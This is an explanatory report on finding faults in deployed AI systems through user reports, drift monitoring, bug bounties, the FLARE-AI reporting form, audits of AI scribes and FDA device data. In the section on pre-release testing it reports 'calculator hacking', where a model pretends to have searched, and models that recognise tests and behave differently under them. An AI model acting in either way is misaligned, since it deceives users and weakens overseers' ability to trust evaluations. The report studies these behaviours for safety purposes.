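# User reports, drift detection and bug bounties as ways to find faults in deployed AI systems

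## Why faults appear after release, and three ways to find them

An AI system that has passed its tests can still go wrong in use. Its operator, the company or institution that runs it, has three main ways to find out. People who use the system or are affected by its decisions can report what went wrong. Statistical monitoring can raise an alert when the system's inputs or results move away from their usual pattern. Outside researchers can look for faults in return for payment, under programmes called bug bounties. Software companies used all three methods before modern AI existed, and the methods now apply to systems as different as a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk and a chatbot that millions of people use every day.

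### What counts as a fault

A deployed AI system includes the model (the trained program that turns an input into a prediction or text), the operator's instructions to the model, its settings, the tools connected to it, and the software and hardware that deliver its answers. Any of these parts can fail even when the model has not changed.

One example is a bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Companies label some emails confidential and set rules, called data loss prevention policies, to keep such text away from tools like Copilot. On January 21, 2026, it emerged that Copilot was summarising labelled emails anyway. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let the assistant pick up items in the Sent and Drafts folders despite the label,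 and began rolling out a fix in early February. Microsoft's explanation did not involve a change to the language model. A test that gave the model thousands of emails and graded its summaries would have missed the fault, because the fault lay in which emails reached the model.

Several words for faults overlap, and people use them loosely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common form for reporting AI faults, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, meaning a condition or behaviour of a system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. An "incident" is a real event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the first word and security specialists use the second. It is more useful to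 keep "vulnerability" for a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

By these definitions, the Copilot code was a flaw and a hazard from the day it went live, and it produced an incident once Copilot summarised an email it should not have touched. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, also classes it as an incident. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) is that unauthorised access to private emails violated privacy rights. No attacker was involved. SearchLeak, another flaw in the Copilot family, was a vulnerability, and would count as one even if nobody had ever used it to steal anything. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how a specially built web link could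 make Copilot reveal emails and authentication codes. The security firm Varonis discovered the vulnerability and Microsoft patched it.

### Why testing before release misses faults

Faults appear after release partly because tests cover far fewer conversations than deployment does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a failure occurs independently with probability p in each conversation, a test of m conversations has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ chance of showing it at least once. A test of 1 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10 million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

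Jones and colleagues try to overcome this limit by estimating an elicitation probability for each test query. This is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, and it can be above zero even when every answer sampled so far looks safe. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a line fitted to the ten highest scores (on a suitable scale) can be extended to much larger volumes. When they used 900 test queries to forecast misuse at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough for a warning, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that test queries resemble those of real users.

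Testing before release often misses faults. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in ways nobody considered during development. Testers also tend to pick difficult or provocative prompts, so their results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will encounter a failure.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a remedy. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92%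 of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

One of its forecasts was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, per 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seem to come from differences between the simulated environment and the live one. Williams and colleagues calculate that the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. So even a test built from real conversations can be badly wrong if it omits or poorly imitates the parts of the deployed system that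 surround the model.

Models may also behave differently because they can tell that they are in a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of conventional test runs as evaluations, and only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted. Explicit reasoning about being evaluated appeared in 1.2–26.8% of runs in tests for deception and cheating, against 0.018% of real conversations. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, some models can distinguish the two settings and alter their behaviour accordingly.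 Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well in use.

Even a perfect test reflects only the conditions at the time of the test. For example, a model might predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. If the hospital begins to admit older patients, the inputs have changed, which is data drift. If a new treatment means that patients with the same readings now recover more often, the relation between the inputs and the correct answer has changed, which is concept drift. Williams and colleagues note that world events, newly connected tools and the seasons all change what people ask language models. In their data, the typical swing in a misbehaviour's frequency while one model was in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions during that time make the comparison less reliable.

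Operators keep changing a product after its release, and those updates are another source of faults. Late on July 7, 2025, xAI updated Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and the update brought back old instructions that the company had meant to retire. One instruction was for Grok to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering. Grok began to publish antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* treats that explanation as an excuse and traces the affair to Elon Musk's wish to give Grok his own politics. On either account, tests of an earlier version could not have covered instructions added later. Testing each update catches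 only some faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 2026 bug in its coding assistant that got through code reviews and automated tests. If an operator makes a silent change, meaning one it does not tell users about, users can notice it only through the system's behaviour.

### Three channels and how to compare them

| Channel | What goes in | Who does the looking | What comes out |
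|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Complaints, ratings and descriptions from people who used the system or felt its effects | Those people notice the problem; staff or an outside group sort and compare the reports | An account of one bad result or, with enough reports, a pattern |
| Drift detection | Records of inputs and outputs and, where available, the correct answers | Software compares recent records with a reference period; an analyst follows up | An alert that something has changed, usually without the cause |
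| Bug bounties | Deliberate attempts to make the system fail, under published rules | Outside researchers, then the operator's reviewers | A description of a flaw that others can reproduce, and a payment if it qualifies |

Four measures help in comparing the three channels. The first is which faults each channel can reveal. People can report only what they notice. A rejected loan applicant sees their own refusal, but not that the system turns down applicants from their district twice as often as others. Monitoring can detect such a gap if someone records the district, but a gap that existed from the first day is part of the reference period and triggers no alarm. Bounty researchers can find a flaw before it has hurt anyone, but they have little reason to look beyond the programme's scope, which is the list of products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts or pays for reports.

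Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a fault and the alarm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on August 5, which the company began investigating only in late August, after user complaints had kept growing. Monitoring can be quicker, but not always. For example, if a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, it takes the full 30 days to confirm a prediction that a patient won't return.

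A false alarm is a report or statistical alert with no real fault behind it. Suppose a monitor checks 200 quantities a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alert. A system with no faults will then set off about two alerts a day. The operator can require stronger evidence before each alert, but real faults will then go unnoticed for longer. Human reports involve the same trade-off. Some users mistake an ordinary bad answer for a decline in the system, and some researchers submit flaws that are harmless or that nobody can reproduce. Staff must triage reports, sorting them by validity, severity and the team that should act, and each false alarm leaves them less time for real faults.

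Finding faults also burdens some people and benefits others. A user who writes a careful report gives up time, mostly for the benefit of the operator and later users. That is one reason to expect a low reporting rate, the share of people who report a problem they encounter. The operator pays for monitoring and decides what to measure and whom to tell. A bounty pays researchers only for reports that qualify under its rules, so some of their work goes unpaid. Under every channel, the people harmed by a fault bear the consequences of slow detection.

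### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) is the US government's main survey of this field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026. In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collect the problems that practitioners and researchers describe. They present documenting these challenges as their main contribution, and do not validate any methods. They call validated methods, best practices and even shared terms "nascent".

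The material comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the document gives a total of more than 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are only near-verbatim. The review of papers stopped at June 2025. The results are therefore a good guide to what worried practitioners in mid-2025, but they don't measure how common each problem is.

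Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including quality and transparency
- security: exposure to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether the system follows laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: wide effects on people, which the authors frame as "human flourishing"

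Drift detection falls mostly under functionality, user feedback under human factors, and bounties under security. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected how people and systems interact.

They also separate gaps, areas that need more attention, from barriers, known obstacles to doing the work well. One gap in drift detection is the lack of agreed baselines for what counts as normal performance and how far it may fall before someone must act. One barrier is a shortage of reliable correct answers to check a deployed system against, since these often arrive late, cost too much or never come. Another is that tracking a system over long periods is laborious. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and what happens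 to drift measurements when the operator keeps intervening in the system.

User feedback has a different problem. One participant expected that people would ignore automatic requests such as pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that people may not report faults because it is too much trouble or because they don't know they can. The number of complaints therefore depends on both how many failures occur and how willing people are to complain, so an operator who sees complaints rise cannot tell from the count alone which has changed.

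Incidents are hard to share for organisational and legal reasons, and because some parties have little interest in sharing them. Participants did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability. Each public database applies its own criteria, no central body receives reports, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Guidance is also lacking on what to do after finding an anomaly. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Participants also described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and pointed out that some of those who hold socially useful information have reasons to keep it from the public.

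## How reports from users and the public are collected

A report begins when someone notices a problem with an AI system and decides to tell somebody. It is useful only if it reaches a team that can act on it and has enough detail for that team to find the fault. Reports get lost at several points along the way, and many problems are never reported.

### From a rating button to the right team

The quickest way to report a chatbot's answer is to press the thumbs-down button under it. According to OpenAI's help pages, a ChatGPT user who wants to report a dangerous answer taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. A thumbs down alone shows which answer the user disliked, but not whether they found it false, offensive or too long. The menu and any written comment narrow down the reason, but they take more effort, and some people will give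 up before finishing.

People can also fill in a web form, such as OpenAI's *Report Content* form, which covers illegal content and possible breaches of the company's policies. The person reporting provides links to the material and says whether they believe it is illegal. Copyright and trademark complaints go through two other forms. Someone who receives a link to another person's ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

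All these routes work only if the reporter has seen what the system produced. A loan applicant rejected by a lender's model has no report button and may not know that a model was involved. Any complaint goes to the lender, which may have no legal duty to accept it. If another company built the model, that company learns of the problem only if the lender passes the complaint on.

Even regular users may have no thumbs buttons, because Anthropic lets the administrator of an organisation's account switch them off for all members. An employer might do this to keep conversations confidential, but its staff then lose the easiest way to report a fault.

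Security teams have separate inboxes, set up mainly for ordinary software vulnerabilities. The security channel in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes problems with the content of a model's responses. The policy directs safety issues and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse) to another email address, and asks for enough detail to replicate them. Anthropic also has a form for universal jailbreaks, which consistently get past safety measures across many harmful questions, but it covers only questions about biological threats.

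Separate channels send reports to people with the right skills, but the reporter has to diagnose the problem before choosing one. Suppose a chatbot's answer includes a stranger's phone number. The model may have invented it, memorised it during training or retrieved it from another customer's account. Different teams would handle these faults, and the user can't tell which one occurred. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, concluded from its own field research that ChatGPT's reporting system falls short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

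Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their reporting rules, and the problems these rules most often excluded were jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 320 public incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content, whereas the rules concentrated on technical vulnerabilities and tended to exclude failures of that kind.

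People can also report failures without going through the company. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers. According to Piao and colleagues, reviewers check each submission by hand and add tags and categories. The database had 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. It mostly gathers cases that have already appeared in the news, so a failure known only to the person it harmed is unlikely to be there. Longpre and colleagues list no process for passing the database's reports to the developers concerned.

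Other people post about faults on social media. This can alert a developer quickly, but a post that demonstrates a jailbreak reaches potential attackers at the same time. Researchers can also learn from posts about faults. *Evaluation of Socio-Technical Mechanisms*, a 2026 study, used Reddit discussions to trace how errors in AI-written medical notes might become part of a patient's record. Nobody could independently verify the posters' accounts.

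### What the forms ask for

For FLARE-AI, their proposed common reporting form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and incident databases. They identified five recurring problems:

- People struggle to find the channels, and to learn what happens after they submit a report.
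- The channels accept different kinds of problem and sort them into incompatible categories.
- The forms collect different information and often leave out details that matter for triage.
- Recipients rarely share reports with others whose systems may have the same flaw.
- Few channels give guidance on evidence that may be illegal to possess.

Even AI researchers often did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, 9 have a way to make reports public, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Anonymity protects people who might face retaliation, such as employees who report faults in their own company's products. But it also prevents the recipient from asking follow-up questions or agreeing with the reporter on when to publish.

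The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53. These are some of the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, alongside their own:

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's vulnerability form on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form on HackerOne, another such platform | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
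| CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle software vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage reporting, but developers wanted more detail because a product name alone often isn't enough to reproduce a fault. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A developer needs to know the version and how the user reached it. The user's location also matters because laws differ. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave an open box for other details.

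Academic researchers pointed out that an outsider reporting a fault usually can't know whether it came from the training data or from the operator's instructions. If a report form requires an answer to questions like this, people will guess.

FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both sides by basing later questions on earlier answers. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Someone reporting a chatbot's harmful medical advice would therefore skip the questions about attackers' methods unless they thought someone could exploit the flaw. Many fields are optional, and people can select "unknown" for questions that need specialist knowledge.

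### Sending one report to several developers

The same flaw can affect several companies' models. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on three chatbots has to find three reporting channels and fill in three forms with much the same information. If the researcher reports to only one company, the others may never find out. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same vulnerability.

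A reporter using FLARE-AI fills in one form. The system turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected models and the type of flaw. The reporter selects recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends a copy to each one selected, through a software connection or an official email address. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

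Easier distribution could also create more work for recipients. Security researchers warned that reports differing by only a few words in a prompt could flood the system. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, not just exact copies. So far the evidence for FLARE-AI comes from consultations and from sessions in which researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team fixed the confusing terms and missing options found in those sessions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form raises the reporting rate or speeds up triage.

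### Evidence that may be illegal to possess

If an image generator produces sexual images of children, saving one as proof or attaching it to a report may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, meaning that a person can be guilty without bad intent. Following the usual advice to include evidence and steps to reproduce the fault could therefore put a reporter in legal danger and spread the material further.

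In their comparison, only the AI Incident Database includes guidance on this material in its reporting form, although Google's programme directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material. If the reporter answers yes, it blocks the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

Child-safety organisations recommended two separate reports for child sexual abuse material. The detailed report would go to a body that handles this material, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and would follow that body's instructions. The other would go to FLARE-AI and would name the model and state that the risk existed, but leave out the images and prompts. Some experts also wanted to remove or limit the free-text boxes, because a detailed description might count as distributing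 illegal content.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The doctor was in the room, so they are well placed to catch mistakes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, commented on notes from a scribe made by the company Abridge. The data cover 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025.

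Doctors left written feedback on 467 of those appointments, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments, and one doctor wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total.

Dai and colleagues used software to group comments with similar meanings. After they removed 77 that were irrelevant to safety, the largest group was medication errors (72 comments, or 18.5% of the rest), including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for gradually reducing a medicine. Another 59 comments (15.1%) described gaps in the record of important discussions, such as the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 (9.5%) reported that the scribe had mixed up who said what or who was present. The remaining comments also include complaints about layout and wording, so "safety-related" is a loose label for them.

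The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine. It seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented often, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues tried a simple correction for such heavy commenters, but it didn't work. On its first pass, the sorting software left 148 of the 467 comments ungrouped, although some clearly described safety problems.

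A separate survey reached many more people, collecting 428 responses from 279 doctors, of whom 50 used Abridge and the rest used other scribes. Some praised the accuracy of the notes, while others described wrong vaccination records and invented diagnoses. The surveyed doctors differed from those in the app study, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many doctors evidently give feedback when asked.

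Comments show what kinds of fault exist, but not how common they are. An audit can estimate their frequency by checking a set of notes whether or not anyone has complained. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes an audit at the University of California, Davis, where 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The hospital asked each doctor to assess 20 drafts from their own appointments, using a form that typically took 38 seconds to fill in, and they assessed 356 drafts in total.

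The reviewers found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed real information from the visit. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. For example, one draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

About 32% of the Davis drafts lost marks for quality, while 0.93% of the San Francisco appointments drew a comment. Dividing the second figure by the first, which gives about 3%, isn't a valid way to estimate what share of faulty notes doctors report, because the hospitals, doctors and periods differed and the two scribes may not make errors equally often. The Davis reviewers also counted anything they would have included in the note themselves, while some San Francisco comments were feature requests or praise. The audit relied on early adopters, most of whom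 reviewed fewer notes than the hospital had asked for.

To measure a reporting rate, a hospital would need to audit a random sample of notes from one scribe, then count how many of the faulty notes doctors had commented on. If 300 notes in the sample were faulty and doctors had commented on six of them, the reporting rate for that scribe at that hospital would be 2%.

Dai and colleagues note that doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Comparing the drafts with the finished notes can reveal these unreported problems. In the Davis figures, the average share of words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. But edits alone don't reliably show whether a draft was wrong, because a doctor may rewrite a correct sentence for style or miss a wrong dose. Taylor proposes tracking edits alongside doctors' ratings.

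### AI devices in the FDA's database

Some AI products count as medical devices, and their makers must by law report certain problems. In the United States, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. These reports go into MAUDE, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains. The FDA's list of AI devices now has 1,614 entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

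*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices in a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. In the paper's text, more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, but in its table the four product types with the most reports accounted for about 82%. On either figure, most of the devices had few reports or none.

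A device can have many reports because it is very widely used or because its maker is unusually careful about reporting, so a high count does not show that it is dangerous. MAUDE does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The reports are also often incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Two reports recorded deaths, but in both cases the person who contacted the company did not indicate that the device was to blame.

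Babic and colleagues also describe faults that no single report could reveal. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are badly wrong, even though each individual result could look like bad luck. Unhelpful tools also go unreported, because doctors may ignore them and the rules do not normally treat that as a reportable event.

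Newer research suggests that many serious problems leave no trace in these records. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Only 52 had any report in MAUDE. Of the 43 devices later recalled, 22 had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. Ren and colleagues may have missed some reports or notices because they searched by the names of makers and devices. Makers can also find faults through their own checks, so a recall can happen without a prior report.

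In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports about listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One device, the TruDi Navigation System, shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. At least ten of the later reports involved injuries, and two patients who had strokes are suing.

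That increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the AI caused the injuries. The figures do not include how many operations used the device in each period, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. In another case, Medtronic reviewed at least 16 reports alleging that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, and concluded that the device had missed only one. Medtronic had the best access to the evidence but also the most to lose from a finding of fault, and it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

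### Who reports and who stays silent

More than 95% of MAUDE reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts the share of US reports from hospitals and other health facilities at about 0.5%, and from voluntary reporters at about 0.7%. Clinicians and patients may first alert the manufacturer, which then files the official report. The public record therefore depends heavily on what manufacturers hear and how they interpret it.

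Surveys confirm that many health workers who see problems don't report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys about medical devices of all kinds. About 45% of health professionals said they had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from slightly different sets of surveys, and results varied widely between surveys. The share of events reported could be even lower than these figures suggest, because someone who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported.

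The effort of reporting and not knowing how to do it only partly explain why faults go unreported. Some people never notice the fault. For example, a patient may not see the AI-written note, and a busy doctor may miss an invented symptom. A doctor who notices a wrong dose can correct it in seconds and may see no need to report it. Staff may also fear blame or retaliation. Those who do report are therefore likely to be unusually confident, persistent or annoyed, and their complaints may not represent the problems other people have.

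Reports can reveal a fault before it does more damage, but an operator also has reasons to avoid them. Each report takes staff time, and a written record that the operator knew about a problem can be used against it in court. A medical device manufacturer that learns of a serious event also has 30 days to tell the FDA. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study that found more than 1.2 million late reports about devices of all kinds. Over 400,000 of them came more than six months after the manufacturer had learned of the event.

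Some reports also understate the number of events. The FDA lets manufacturers combine certain events into summary reports. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of 6,308 such reports. They found that 55% of the reports were late. In 423 of the reports, the manufacturer had entered "1" as the number of events, which left 11,902 events out of the count. These figures don't show whether manufacturers delayed or undercounted on purpose.

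Public counts can also make a company that makes reporting easy and files every complaint look worse than a competitor that has just as many faults but hides its reporting form. Compulsory reporting only partly solves this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as reactions to vaccines. It recommends that governments combine mandatory and voluntary reports of harm from AI, and give the system the means and incentives to deal with under-reporting.

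## How many separate reports become evidence of a fault

One rejected loan applicant's complaint can't show whether the bank's model treats a whole group badly, but two hundred complaints might if someone collects them and compares the people who complained with everyone who applied. The comparison has to allow for low reporting rates, which may also differ between groups.

Jessica Dai of the University of California, Berkeley, who led the study of doctors' comments on AI scribes, has worked with several groups of co-authors on how to organise such a collection and how to test it statistically.

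### From single reports to action

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports about one system over time and analysing them together to evaluate it, which it calls aggregated individual reporting. The "evaluated system" is the subject of the reports, such as ChatGPT or a loan model that several banks share. The "affected population" is everyone who may report, which can include people who never use the system, such as patients whose doctors use an AI scribe. An administrator collects and analyses the reports.

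People report specific experiences with the system, and the administrator combines the reports as they arrive. If the combined reports meet some condition, the administrator acts. For example, a hospital might find from the reports that its AI scribe often makes mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule. It could then tell the scribe's maker and warn its doctors to check those entries.

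Most existing channels lack at least one of these steps. A bug bounty usually deals with each flaw separately. The AI Incident Database covers many different systems, so adding up its entries reveals little about any one of them. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that takes all three steps for an AI system.

### Who should run the scheme

A developer that collects reports about its own product has the most information. It knows when it released each update and can check complaints against further data. It can also withdraw a bad version within hours. But it can define the reporting scheme so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports, or keep the findings to itself.

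A customer, such as a hospital that buys an AI scribe, can change how its staff use the product and press the maker for a fix, but it can't change the model itself. Its interests are closer than the maker's to those of its doctors and patients, although it sees only its own staff's reports.

An outside body, such as a charity or government agency, usually knows little beyond what the reports contain, and has to rely on publicity, the law or political pressure to get a fault fixed. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded in public, but never revealed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare,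 which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, had clearer success. Dai, Raji and colleagues credit it with helping drivers to organise and with directly influencing legislation.

Outside schemes are also hard to keep running, because many depend on foundation grants. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for similar work, no longer exists.

### Vaccine reports and bank complaints

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA have long run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which pools reports about vaccines. Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, describe it as a passive system, meaning the agencies wait for people to report. Reporting is voluntary for patients, but manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events.

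*Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* explains that VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the problem. It receives reports of only a small fraction of adverse events, although people are more likely to report serious ones. A single report of chest pain therefore proves very little, and the agencies that run VAERS look for events that are reported unusually often.

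One common method, disproportionality analysis, compares the reports about one product with the reports about others. If 2% of the reports about one vaccine mention fainting, compared with 0.5% of those about all other vaccines, fainting is four times as prominent in that vaccine's reports. Analysts can make this comparison without knowing how many people received each vaccine, but it can't show how common fainting is or what caused it. Publicity can also distort the result by encouraging people to report. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of 21 years of VAERS data, warns about this problem. The study used four versions of the method and counted a signal only when all four agreed.

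The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, instead passes each complaint about a bank to the bank itself, which must respond. Suppose a faulty rule makes a bank charge 500 customers a $30 fee they don't owe, and 20 of them complain. The bank can refund those 20 and close their cases without fixing the rule or refunding the other 480 customers.

Dai, Raji and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, what the complaints showed as a whole has not prompted any enforcement action or legislation. Academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the same complaints together, so the data can support pooled analysis even though the agency designed the process around individual cases.

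### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of the population

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turns pooled reports into a formal test for unequal harm. It needs two numbers for each group of people:

- p, the group's share of everyone who could have reported, such as all loan applicants
- q, the group's share of the reports

The test checks whether q is more than β times p, where β (beta) is a number the administrator chooses. If a group makes up 10% of applicants (p) and β is 1.75, the test checks for convincing evidence that the group's long-run share of reports (q) is above 17.5%.

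A group's high share of reports could mean that the group suffers more harm, or only that its members report more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai, Gradu and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. The number of reports includes mistaken ones, so a group can have a high ratio because its harmed members often report or because its unharmed members do.

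The number of reports per member of a group equals its rate of harm multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio. The same is true of the whole population. Dividing the first by the second gives:

q/p = relative risk × (the group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ the population's ratio)

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the population's average rate. If q/p is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then the relative risk is at least β/b. In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group experiences harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

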